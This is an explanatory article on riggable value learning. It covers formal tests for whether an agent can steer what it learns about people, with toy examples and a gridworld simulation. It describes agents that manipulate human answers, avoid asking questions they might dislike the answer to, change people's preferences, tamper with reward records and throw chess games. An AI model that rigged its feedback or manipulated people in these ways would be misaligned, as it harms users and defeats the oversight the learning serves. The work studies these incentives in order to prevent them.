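# Riggable value learning: when an agent can steer what it learns about people

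## Why an agent might steer what it learns about people

In value learning, an artificial agent works out what people want from what they say and do, so programmers don't have to write down its goal in full. Some of these agents keep learning while they act, and such an agent can sometimes score better by changing what it learns about people than by doing what they want. Researchers have studied this problem since about 2012, first through thought experiments and later with proofs and simulations.

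An agent takes actions and receives observations, and the sequence of both is its history. Its policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on that history. A reward function assigns a number to each course of events, and the agent's task is to make that number high. An agent that does not yet know which reward function is right needs a learning process, which is a rule that turns a history into probabilities over reward functions. The probabilities before any observations are its prior. Since the agent cannot be sure how events will turn out, it compares policies by expected value, which is the average of the possible rewards, each weighted by its probability.

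Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used a household robot as an example in a 2018 forum post, *Rigged reward learning*. The robot can cook or tidy, and a person decides which. Using invented numbers, suppose a meal earns 10 points if the person wants cooking, a tidy room earns 4 if the person wants tidying, and the wrong job earns nothing. The robot starts out considering the two preferences equally likely. If it cooks without asking, its expected value is half of 10, or 5. If it asks and then does as the person says, it earns 10 half the time and 4 half the time, for a higher expected value of 7.

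### Why designers let agents learn the goal

The alternative is to write the reward function by hand. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares this to designing the scoring of a game. According to the paper, the designer typically starts with something simple that seems to match the user's goals. The agent then finds an easy, unforeseen behaviour that scores well, so the designer adds a complication and tries again. A person in the loop can correct the reward function as the agent finds these exploits.

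One way an agent can learn what people want is inverse reinforcement learning, in which it watches someone act and infers which reward function that person is pursuing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an approach similar in spirit has allowed large language models to follow instructions. The paper also questions a standard assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, that the person already acts more or less optimally. People are often still learning how to get what they want while the agent watches them.

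Other systems ask people questions. People can attend to only so much at once, so their teaching covers some aspects of a task better than others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that asks about the aspects that remain unclear and adds an explanation that directs the person's attention to them. In simulation, the targeted questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right reward function. The robot chooses its questions and directs the person's attention to reduce its own uncertainty, but an agent with something to gain from a particular answer could use the same methods to get it.

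### Learning first, or learning while acting

In the simplest arrangement, the reward function is learned before the agent acts. Engineers collect human judgements, fit a reward function to them, freeze it, and then have an agent optimise it. The agent may exploit errors in the frozen function. That is a real problem, but it differs from steering what is learned, because the agent's behaviour can no longer change what the function rewards.

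Online learning removes this separation. The agent learns the reward function while pursuing it, which Armstrong and colleagues call a "one life" approach. Its actions affect which observations it gets, and those observations determine the reward function used to score its actions. The agent can therefore raise its score by influencing the human feedback it receives.

If the household robot phrases its question so that the person always answers "cook", it counts 10 points every time, compared with 7 for a plain question. But in half of those cases the person wanted a tidy room, and the meal is worth nothing to them. Measured by what the person wanted beforehand, steering the answer earns 5 points on average, which is worse than asking plainly and no better than not asking. The robot counts 10 because it scores itself with whichever reward function it holds at the end.

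Learning facts does not usually have this defect. A robot with a false map of the kitchen bumps into the table and gets less reward. A robot with a false belief about its goal may lose no reward as it measures it, and it gains reward if the false goal is easier to achieve. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, attributed the difference to the agent already having values while it learns new ones. It cannot start without values, because it would then have no reason to do anything, including learn. The problem is worst for an agent that has to "learn on the job", because its current values shape much of what it does before it finishes learning.

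An agent can have an incentive to steer what it learns about people without scheming to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive for a behaviour as present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. An incentive in this sense is a property of the scoring, and whether a particular system acts on it depends on how that system learns and how capable it is.

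An agent can have a reason to steer what it learns even when people's wishes are definite, as Rohin Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter in May 2020. Suppose Alice has a definite preference between apples and bananas, whichever it is. A robot infers her taste from what she eats, and it finds apples easier to grip. If training rewards the robot according to what it has inferred, it learns to throw the bananas away. Alice then eats an apple, and the robot concludes that she likes apples and earns its reward by serving them. The problem requires only an imperfect inference rule and an agent capable enough to exploit it. Shah thought that most reward-learning setups of the time would have this problem, given powerful enough optimisers.

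Giving an agent slightly more power can be enough to create an incentive to steer what it learns. In another of Armstrong's posts, *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot earns reward for admitting users to the private part of a forum if they know the password. If the bot can only send a fixed request for the password, it learns whether each user knows it and cannot change the answer. If the bot can send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in.

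Having an agent learn first and act later presents two difficulties. First, correction during use is much of the reason for having a person in the loop, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable", meaning that its expected result depends on the agent's policy. Second, the stages are not always as separate as they look. If a company trains next month's system on the reactions of people who used this month's, each round has two stages, but over a year the rounds form a loop. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) modelled the online case in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* and expected many of their results to carry over to offline training in some form, but left the details to later work. Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common way to keep a learner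 from acting on such incentives, but a potentially brittle one if engineers do not know what it is protecting them from.

### The record, the report and the person

An agent that gains from a different lesson can intervene in three places, and it helps to have a fixed name for each.

The *record* is the agent's own record or estimate of what a person wants. The person sets a switch on the household robot to "cook" or "tidy". If the robot flips the switch itself, it changes the record, even though the person has said nothing new and still wants the same thing. The record can also be outside the machine. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a robot whose reward for selling drinks depends on whether the customer has a wristband. The robot gives everybody a wristband and then sells them drinks. In a 2014 post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong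 suggested that a system could more subtly bias its conclusions merely by choosing the order in which it processes the evidence, and that its programmers would have trouble noticing.

The *report* is what the person says or does that the agent takes as evidence. In Shah's example from the Alignment Newsletter, a student named Sandra expects that if she simply asks when a project is due, her teacher will say "later this week". So she asks whether it is due next week or the week after, and the teacher says next week. Armstrong lists other methods for an agent that learns by asking. It could choose which people to ask, ask them when they are tired, use ambiguous words, or offer hypothetical cases that steer them toward the answer it wants. Bribes and threats also belong here. The most extreme method on the list is taking over the communication channel so that the agent can feed itself the answers.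 That changes the record instead, because no person is reporting anything. The missing bananas do change the report, even though nobody speaks.

The *person* here means what the person wants. For example, a news feed scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories. They also point out that switching from clicks to human feedback doesn't remove the problem, because a system can satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Not all such changes are harmful, since people also change their minds because of good arguments, and few would want a system that prevented this.

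These three form a causal chain, in which what a person wants shapes what they report, and the report shapes the record. How someone can check the system depends on where in the chain the agent interfered. If the agent flips its own switch, asking the person plainly will expose the mismatch. If the agent has extracted a misleading answer, the record agrees with what the person said, and the checker has to ask again in a more neutral way. But if the agent has changed the person, the record is accurate and the report is sincere. The checker can then detect the change only by comparing what the person wants now with what they wanted earlier, or would have wanted without the agent.

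An agent can also have a reason to change the person when its reward function isn't learned. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, the post in which Armstrong introduced the 2020 paper, Holtman imagined an agent whose reward is fixed from the start as the amount its human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that reward function, so its learning process passes the formal test. It would still gain by injecting the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The click-predicting news feed is in the same position. A designer therefore has to check whether the agent can change its own goal and whether a fixed goal would give it a reason to change people.

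Everitt and colleagues categorize tampering differently. They use "reward function tampering" for interference with either the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains it, so the term covers both the record and the report. They use "RF-input tampering" for corrupting the information that the reward function receives about the state of the world.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest form of the problem is *Cake, or death!*, which Armstrong had posted on the forum LessWrong by October 2012 and named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, without penalty, which it should value. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will answer "cake", but its learning process updates only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will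 make one cake and score 1. If it does not ask, it will remain evenly split and cause three deaths, each counted at half value, for a score of 1.5. The agent therefore chooses not to ask, because that gives it the higher score.

Armstrong spent several years trying to fix this flaw. A June 2014 post, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, proposed that an agent's expected values should be the same whichever action it takes, so an agent that can predict the answer must already hold the value. A toy model from 2016 has a hundred people called Harry, who all answer "cake", and one called Gertrude, who answers "death"; the agent decides whom to ask. Armstrong first called the flaw "bias" but later renamed it "rigging", because "bias" already had too many meanings. The 2020 paper, written with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, turned these ideas into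 definitions and theorems.

Two related lines of work developed over the same years. One used causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, its goals and other relevant variables, with arrows showing causal links. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gave a method for using such a graph to identify what an agent has an incentive to observe or influence, and *Agent Incentives* (2021) supplied proofs for a later version. The other line concerned recommender systems and their users, and Leike also co-authored the paper with Krueger and Maharaj in that area. Although the vocabularies differ, some terms have similar meanings. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, describe a riggable learning process as akin to one with what Everitt and Hutter had called a feedback tampering incentive.

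## How to test whether a learning process can be rigged

Armstrong and colleagues define riggability precisely enough that someone can check a small system for it by hand. The check shows whether an agent's choice of actions alone can change the reward function the agent should expect to end up with.

A learning process is defined as $P(R \mid h)$, the probability that $R$ is the right reward function given the agent's complete history $h$. This definition is broad enough to include an agent that writes a goal on the ground and then reads it, because the agent observes the writing, and that observation picks out a reward function. In a footnote to *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong considers reserving the word "learning" for better-behaved cases, but he keeps the broad usage because people happily call "ask your programmer" a learning process even though it can be rigged.

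The check also needs a description of the environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation after each action. The agent usually doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has a prior over several. The procedure is then:

1. Write down $P(R \mid h)$ for every complete history.
2. Pick a policy and use the prior to work out how probable each history is under that policy.
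3. Average the reward functions over those histories, weighting by probability. The result is the expected reward function for that policy.
4. Repeat for the other policies and compare the results.

If every policy gives the same expected reward function, the process is unriggable. If any two differ, it is riggable.

Step 3 may look odd, since it averages rules and not numbers. But the average of two reward functions is just the rule that gives each course of events the average of their two numbers. In symbols, the expected reward function under a policy $\pi$ is

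$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R .$$

The results also have to match when the checker starts from any partial history the agent could reach, because an agent that can't steer the learning on its first move might be able to later. Policies that choose actions at random need no separate check, because their results are averages of the results for deterministic policies.

*Learning and manipulating learning* gives about the simplest possible example. Someone has tossed a coin that the agent has not seen. The right reward function is $R_H$ if the coin shows heads and $R_T$ if it shows tails. If the agent looks, it will become certain of $R_H$ half the time and of $R_T$ half the time, so its expected reward function is an equal mix of the two. If it doesn't look, it stays evenly split, which gives the same mix. Looking changes how certain the agent will be but not its expected reward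 function, so the process is unriggable. Now suppose the agent can also turn the coin to heads itself. Under that policy the expected reward function is $R_H$ alone. This one extra action makes the process riggable, as the freedom to send any message did for the password bot in *Rigging is a form of wireheading*.

### A child, two parents and three priors

The main example in the 2020 paper is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, then adopts the reward function $R_B$ if the answer is "banker" and $R_D$ if it is "doctor". Banking is the easier way to earn reward because $R_B$ gives 10 and $R_D$ gives 1.

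The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The child will hear "banker" in BB and BD if it asks the mother, and in BB and DB if it asks the father. The two policies therefore have the same expected result exactly when the child considers BD and DB equally likely.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Verdict |
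|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree; BB and DD are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable and uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent; all four environments are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Armstrong and colleagues observe that the child in the bottom row isn't really learning anything. It chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask the mother even if asking her lowers its reward under both reward functions.

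All three rows use the same rule for turning answers into careers and differ only in the prior. So nobody can certify a learning rule without considering what the agent believes about its environment. Holtman, who came up with the example of the teacher drugged into smiling, warned that if people's answers are plainly open to influence, an agent whose prior rules this out may pass the test, but its strange assumptions could make it unsafe or just very inefficient. Holtman tried to construct a toy example and found none that made things clearer, but the parents give a mild one. Suppose the child is certain that they agree when in fact they don't. It passes the test and has no motive to prefer either parent, yet its career depends entirely on which of them it happens to ask, and it believes it has discovered a fact.

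### The martingale property

When a process is unriggable, the agent has a definite expected reward function at every point along the way, and there is no need to specify what it will do next. Write this as $e(h)$ for a partial history $h$. Then for any action $a$ the agent might take,

$$e(h) = \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\; e(hao),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible observations and $hao$ is the history with that action and observation added. In words, the expected reward function now equals the average of the ones the agent may have after its next observation, whatever it does. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example: it will go up or down, but its expected value after the next bet is what the gambler has now.

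Beliefs about ordinary facts have this property if the believer updates them correctly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of milk in the fridge. Opening the door will raise that to 100% with probability 0.6 and lower it to zero with probability 0.4, so the average is still 60%. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the fridge to explain why the property doesn't prevent learning. The person learns about the milk from what they see in the fridge, not from deciding to look. Everitt and Hutter compare cheating to opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. The person knows in advance what they will see, and if they count it as evidence, the average moves to 100%.

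In 2015 Armstrong applied the same requirement to values and called it "conservation of expected ethics". If $C(u)$ stands for the statement that $u$ is the correct reward function, then for every $u$ and every action $a$,

$$E\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

The agent may go from 50% to complete certainty, so long as it considers certainty in either direction equally likely beforehand.

A designer can't assume that a trained system has the martingale property, even for factual questions. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models on forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers. A second model rated how strongly each answer leaned one way before and after the reasoning. They then fitted a line to see whether the starting belief predicted the change. The slope of that line is the score, and it should be zero for a correct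 reasoner. Violations were widespread. The models tended to move further toward their starting belief, and on questions with known answers a higher score went with lower accuracy.

That tests the agent's reasoning, and it can't replace the comparison between policies. Armstrong's 2018 post *Reward function learning* separates two requirements for an unriggable process. The current belief must equal the expected future belief, and the process must not depend on the policy. An agent that always turns the coin to heads, and knows that it will, meets the first requirement because it is certain of $R_H$ from the outset and stays certain. Someone who watched only this agent would find nothing wrong, and would have to ask what it would have concluded had it left the coin alone.

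### When there is a fact to be learned

The top two rows of the table have identical numbers but describe different situations. If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. If their answers are independent, there is no such fact until the child chooses which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues capture the difference with a second definition. Let $\mu$ stand for an environment. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule $P(R \mid \mu)$, giving the probabilities of the reward functions in each environment, such that for every history

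$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The environment determines the reward function, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. When the parents agree, the reward function is $R_B$ in BB and $R_D$ in DD.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the proof is short. Beliefs about the environment are beliefs about facts, so their expected future value equals their present value whatever policy the agent follows. (The policy chooses actions using only the history, so the agent's own choices tell it nothing new about the environment.) The expected reward function is a weighted sum of those beliefs, and the weights $P(R \mid \mu)$ don't depend on the policy either. Averaging over histories therefore gives

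$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu),$$

and $\pi$ has disappeared from the right-hand side. The same argument works from any partial history.

The middle row of the table shows that the reverse doesn't hold. If the process with independent parents were uninfluenceable, the fixed rule would have to determine which reward function is right in BD, where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor".

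- If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD remain, equally likely, and the child is certain of $R_B$. The average of two probabilities can be 1 only if both of them are 1. So the rule has to give $R_B$ probability 1 in BD.
- If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", BD and DD remain, equally likely, and the child is certain of $R_D$. By the same reasoning, the rule has to give $R_D$ probability 1 in BD.

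These can't both be true, so no such rule exists. The argument holds even if the probabilities are unequal, as long as BD has a nonzero probability, and a mirror-image argument covers DB. This learning process is therefore uninfluenceable only if the child is certain that its parents agree.

Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical statistics in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). A treatment can have no average effect because it helps some patients and harms others equally. An unriggable process resembles this. Switching from the mother to the father changes the correct reward function from banker to doctor in BD and from doctor to banker in DB, and the changes cancel. An uninfluenceable process is more like a treatment that has no effect on any patient. Carey offered the comparison as a guess, and it covers only effects on which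 reward function is correct, since looking at the coin does change what the agent believes.

Neither property ensures that an agent learns the right thing. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant answers at random. "Do what the adult says", "do what the infant says", and "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" are all uninfluenceable, as is a process that never updates.

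Sensible-sounding procedures can also fail. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If it immediately asks a guard at random and treats the answer as correct, it is learning in the formal sense, though quite possibly learning the opposite of what people want. Working out which guard is truthful and then asking that one seems much better, but this procedure is riggable. Suppose the AI is almost sure that the red guard is truthful and would say "cake", but death is easier to provide. The AI doesn't have to accept any answer until it has the truthful guard's, so it can walk away, or take control of the guard and force the answer "death".

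*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "uninfluenceable" to describe the person rather than the learning process. In that paper, someone's reward function is uninfluenceable if, whatever policy the AI follows, it develops as it would if the AI did nothing. Either property can hold without the other. The click-predicting news feed can change its readers even though its learning process is uninfluenceable, and the robot that throws away the bananas can rig what it learns about Alice even if her taste never changes.

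### Passing the test and playing to lose

An influenceable process can cause trouble even when it passes the expectation test exactly. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess-playing agent whose side depends on a coin flip. On heads it plays white and gets 1 point if white wins. On tails it plays black and gets 1 point if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

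Whether or not the agent makes the swap, it has a 1/2 chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 1/2 chance of being rewarded for a black win. The swap doesn't change the expected reward function, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent always earns its point when its opponent wins. Losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap and plays to lose.

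The test misses this because it averages over the coin's outcomes, and each reward function still comes up as often as before the swap. The swap changes which reward function goes with which side of the board, and the designer cared about that pairing.

A test that only checks whether an AI's actions change the average answer it expects can let the AI manipulate people. *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough*, a post from June 2016, describes an AI that learns from people's answers and considers two answers equally likely. It could build a robot that predicts people's answers and rewires them to give the opposite ones, or one that rewires them to answer at random. Neither plan changes the average, so both pass the test, as simply asking people does.

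Armstrong had already found a flaw of this kind in the 2015 paper, using the agent that must choose between baking cakes and causing deaths. In this version, the agent can make three of one or one of the other, and it will find out which is easy before it has to act. It thinks each is equally likely to be the right one to value, so it plans to make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 1.5. Suppose a reliable source is ready to tell it that the hard one is right. Once told, it would make one of those and score 1, so it avoids being told. Yet conservation of expected ethics is satisfied, because the set-up is symmetric between cake and death, and the agent's probability that cake is right is 1/2 whether it listens or not.

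Armstrong's remedy was to demand more. The expectation has to stay the same given any fact $f$ the agent might know:

$$E\big[P(C(u) \mid f, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid f).$$

If the agent knows that death is easy and that it would be told the hard option is right, it must already rule out death without listening. It therefore gains nothing by staying ignorant.

To check a process against this stronger condition after it has passed the basic test, run the test again as though the agent already knew some hidden fact. Suppose the chess player knows that the coin will land heads. It is then certain to be rewarded for a white win if it doesn't make the swap and for a black win if it does, so the process fails. Suppose the child with independent parents knows that the environment is BD. Asking the mother then gives "banker" and asking the father gives "doctor", so this process fails too. If the parents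 agree, telling the child that the environment is BB makes no difference to the comparison, because both parents say "banker".

### An uninfluenceable equivalent

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For every unriggable learning process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined over a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every history. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore behave the same way under either process.

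This seems to contradict the proof about BD, which showed that no fixed rule can work for the child with independent parents. But that proof assumed that the rule had to choose between $R_B$ and $R_D$. The theorem only requires the averages to match, so the rule may use mixtures of the two, including mixtures with negative weights. For the independent parents, one such rule is:

| Environment | Reward function |
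|---|---|
| BB | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| BD | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| DB | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| DD | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ |

To verify it, let the child ask the mother and hear "banker". BB and BD remain, equally likely, so the expected reward function is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) = R_B .$$

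This is what the original process gives. With the example's numbers, BB is worth 14.5 and BD is worth 5.5, which average to the 10 points awarded for banking. If the mother says "doctor", DB and DD remain, the $R_B$ terms cancel, and the result is $R_D$. The father's answers work the same way.

The strange coefficients for each environment come from taking the child's expected reward function before it asks anyone, $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, and adding the changes that both parents' answers would cause, including the answer that the child never hears. A "banker" from either parent would add $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, and a "doctor" would subtract the same amount. The two changes add together in BB and cancel in BD. Assigning $2R_B$ to BB, $2R_D$ to DD and zero to the two mixed environments also gives the right averages.

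Sometimes the original environments aren't enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose that both parents write down their answers, and the child chooses one parent and then sees both answers, but only the chosen parent's answer counts. The child then knows exactly which environment it is in. In BD it is certain of $R_B$ if it chose the mother and of $R_D$ if it chose the father, and there is no other environment to average with. The theorem still holds, but only because it allows impossible environments, in which the child's choice of parent changes what the parents have already written. The construction adds twelve of these to the original four and gives each of the sixteen a probability of 1/16. The impossible environments cancel out in the child's predictions, so it still predicts the right observations.

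The theorem is not very reassuring. The chess process is unriggable, so it too has an uninfluenceable equivalent. That equivalent leads to the same behaviour, so an agent using it would still make the swap and throw the game. Uninfluenceability is meaningful when a designer would recognise the environments as ways the world might be. If the environments include worlds in which a choice rewrites answers already on paper, then "learning which world one is in" can describe almost any behaviour that passes the expectation test.

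### What extra information does

Armstrong argued in 2021 that a learning process that is unriggable but influenceable is unlikely to stay that way in practice, because it depends on a coincidence that almost any new information will upset.

For the child with independent parents, the coincidence is that BD and DB are equally likely. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary before asking anyone, and the diary makes it 80% likely that she will say "banker". The father is still only 50% likely to say it. The child would like to hear "banker" and can now make that answer more likely by asking the mother instead of the father, so the process has become riggable. Strictly speaking, if finding the diary was always possible, the process was riggable all along, because the full test covers every partial history the child might reach.

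If the parents had agreed on an answer, the same diary would have been harmless, because it would have raised the chance of "banker" to 80% for both of them. A common cause behind the two answers protects the process, and it doesn't much matter what that cause is. Armstrong imagined a ghost with its own view of the child's career, which possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask. A child with no other information can't distinguish the ghost from independent parents, because the probability of each answer to each question is the same in both cases. But evidence about the ghost's opinion shifts the expected answer from both parents equally, while evidence about one independent parent shifts only that parent's expected answer.

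The robot in *Reward function learning* has the same weakness. It settles on the first answer it gets, from the adult or the infant, and it passes the test as long as it considers every combination of answers equally likely. But once it learns that the adult will say "cook", no starting belief makes the two questions equivalent again. If it becomes certain about cooking, it can still change its expected result by asking the infant, who may say "wash". If it stays evenly split, it can guarantee "cook" by asking the adult.

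A designer who finds that a process passes the test should therefore find out why the policies come out equal. If they are equal because each one uncovers the same fact, they will stay equal as the agent learns more. If they are equal only because the agent doesn't know which way each source is biased, the process will become riggable when the agent finds out, and an agent that would gain from one of the answers has a motive to find out.

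## What an agent does when its learning process can be rigged

An agent that is still learning its goal needs some way to compare plans. Armstrong and colleagues score each plan by the reward function that the agent will hold once everything has happened. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h),$$

where $h$ runs over complete histories. For each history, the agent takes the reward functions it would then believe in, weights them by how strongly it would believe in each, and uses them to score everything that happened. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to the histories that its policy makes more likely. The policy therefore counts twice. It affects what happens, and it affects which reward function the agent uses to score what happened.

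Scoring each step by what the agent believes at that step is worse, because the household robot could set its switch to "cook" and earn 10 points for a meal, then flip the switch to "tidy" and earn another 4.

The inner sum gives one number for each history, so it is a reward function. In that sense the learner is an ordinary agent maximising one fixed, composite reward function. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the composite whether the learning process behind it is riggable. An agent that visits the mother to get the answer "banker" may behave exactly like one that earns points for visiting her, so their definitions apply to the learning process and not to the agent's behaviour.

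### Losing under every reward function

An agent that can rig its learning process can do more than favour an easy goal. It can also choose a policy that *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another, which means that the chosen policy's best possible outcome is worse than the other's worst possible outcome under every reward function the process could settle on. The agent could have done better whatever its goal was and however events turned out, so the sacrifice can't be explained as a trade-off made under uncertainty about its goal or as a gamble that it lost.

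The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". As before, $R_B$ is worth 10 and $R_D$ is worth 1, but asking the mother now subtracts a point under both.

| | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Reward function the child adopts | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher than asking the mother under either reward function. But the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. It would give up any amount below 9 points to do so.

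Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice if it maximises $V$. The proof is easiest to follow if each reward function has a pass mark between the two policies' scores, say 9.5 for $R_B$ and 0.5 for $R_D$. Asking the father always scores above the pass mark, and asking the mother always scores below it. If the process is unriggable, both policies lead to $R_B$ with the same probability, so they have the same average pass mark. With independent parents that average is 5, and the child expects 5.5 from asking the father and 4.5 from asking the mother, so it asks the father.

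The child in the table can choose its pass mark by choosing which parent to ask. The pass mark is 9.5 if it asks the mother and 0.5 if it asks the father, and the child gets far more reward by just missing 9.5 than by beating 0.5.

This is only mildly reassuring about unriggable processes, because the chess player that throws its game has one too. Losing as white is the worst result under the reward function for white wins but the best under the one for black wins, so it doesn't count as a sacrifice with certainty.

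The second result is that every riggable process leads to a sacrifice with certainty after some relabelling of its reward functions, while no unriggable process does so after any relabelling. Relabelling a process means keeping its learning rule but replacing the reward functions it learns with different ones. The only restriction is that the replacement preserves averages, so an even mix of two old reward functions becomes an even mix of their two replacements.

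The proof shows how to build the relabelling. Find the last point at which two actions, A and B, lead to different expected reward functions. Choose the new reward functions so that B pays exactly one point more than A under all of them, and any other choice pays nothing. Then set the levels:

| | Pays for A | Pays for B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function expected after A | 1 | 2 |
| Reward function expected after B | −1 | 0 |

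The agent expects to score 1 if it takes A and 0 if it takes B, so it takes A, even though B is better in both rows. The child's question to its mother has the same structure.

The theorem does not show how often a designer's actual rewards will fit this pattern. Without the one-point fee, for example, the child loses nothing by asking its mother. But a riggable agent may behave sensibly because of the particular rewards in use, and a small change to those rewards can produce the sacrifice even if the learning rule stays the same.

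### The child's dilemma on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also ran the child's dilemma as a simulation, on a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. Money is directly north and a stethoscope directly south. $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 for the money, $R_D$ gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 each turn. The agent adopts the career that the first parent it visits recommends. If it visits neither, it stays evenly split between the two careers. It can go to the money or the stethoscope without visiting a parent first.

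The agent used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. The 36 situations were the combinations of twelve squares and three possible beliefs. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. For comparison, they also trained a corrected learner, whose reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked, and they treated her answer as the true reward function.

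| What the agent believes beforehand | What the ordinary agent does | Its own score | Its true score | Corrected learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
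| The parents agree; either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent asks the mother a question even though it already knows what she will say, because its learning rule counts her answer only after the agent has heard it. If it went straight to the money, it would still be evenly split between the two reward functions and would credit itself with only 4.9. So it walks to the mother and back, taking five turns to make a one-turn trip. This is a sacrifice with certainty, since going directly north is better under both reward functions.

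In the second row, the agent avoids asking a question because it knows the answer. Asking the father would commit it to medicine and give it a reward of at most 0.7. If it stays ignorant, it can take the money and count half of 10, minus the step penalty. The money is worth nothing under the true reward function, $R_D$. This is the same evasion as in *Cake, or death!*, but here a learning algorithm found it. The process is riggable even though both parents would give the same answer, because the agent can also choose to ask neither.

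In the third row, by contrast, the process is unriggable, so the agent has no incentive to favor either career. It asks the father because he is closer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then collects something worthless and ends up with −0.3. By the mother's standard, it would have done better to head for the money without asking anyone, which would have averaged 4.9. The father is the wrong parent to ask only because the researchers decided that the mother's answer was the true one. Still, a designer who wants the agent to consult a particular source can't count on an unriggable process to make it do so.

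Anyone can check these numbers by counting steps. The simulation also shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the policies without being told to manipulate anything. Armstrong and colleagues wrote the learning rule by hand and supplied the agent's beliefs as part of each situation, so the results are only weak evidence of how often a large trained system would behave this way. They left tests on common benchmark problems to later work.

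### Can a Bayesian agent rig anything?

All of these agents follow a learning rule that someone wrote down without asking whether it was a sound way to draw conclusions. In May 2020, Rohin Shah, who had come up with the example of Alice's bananas, argued in comments on Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* that a proper Bayesian agent could not rig its learning process. Such an agent starts with probabilities over what people want and updates them correctly on evidence.

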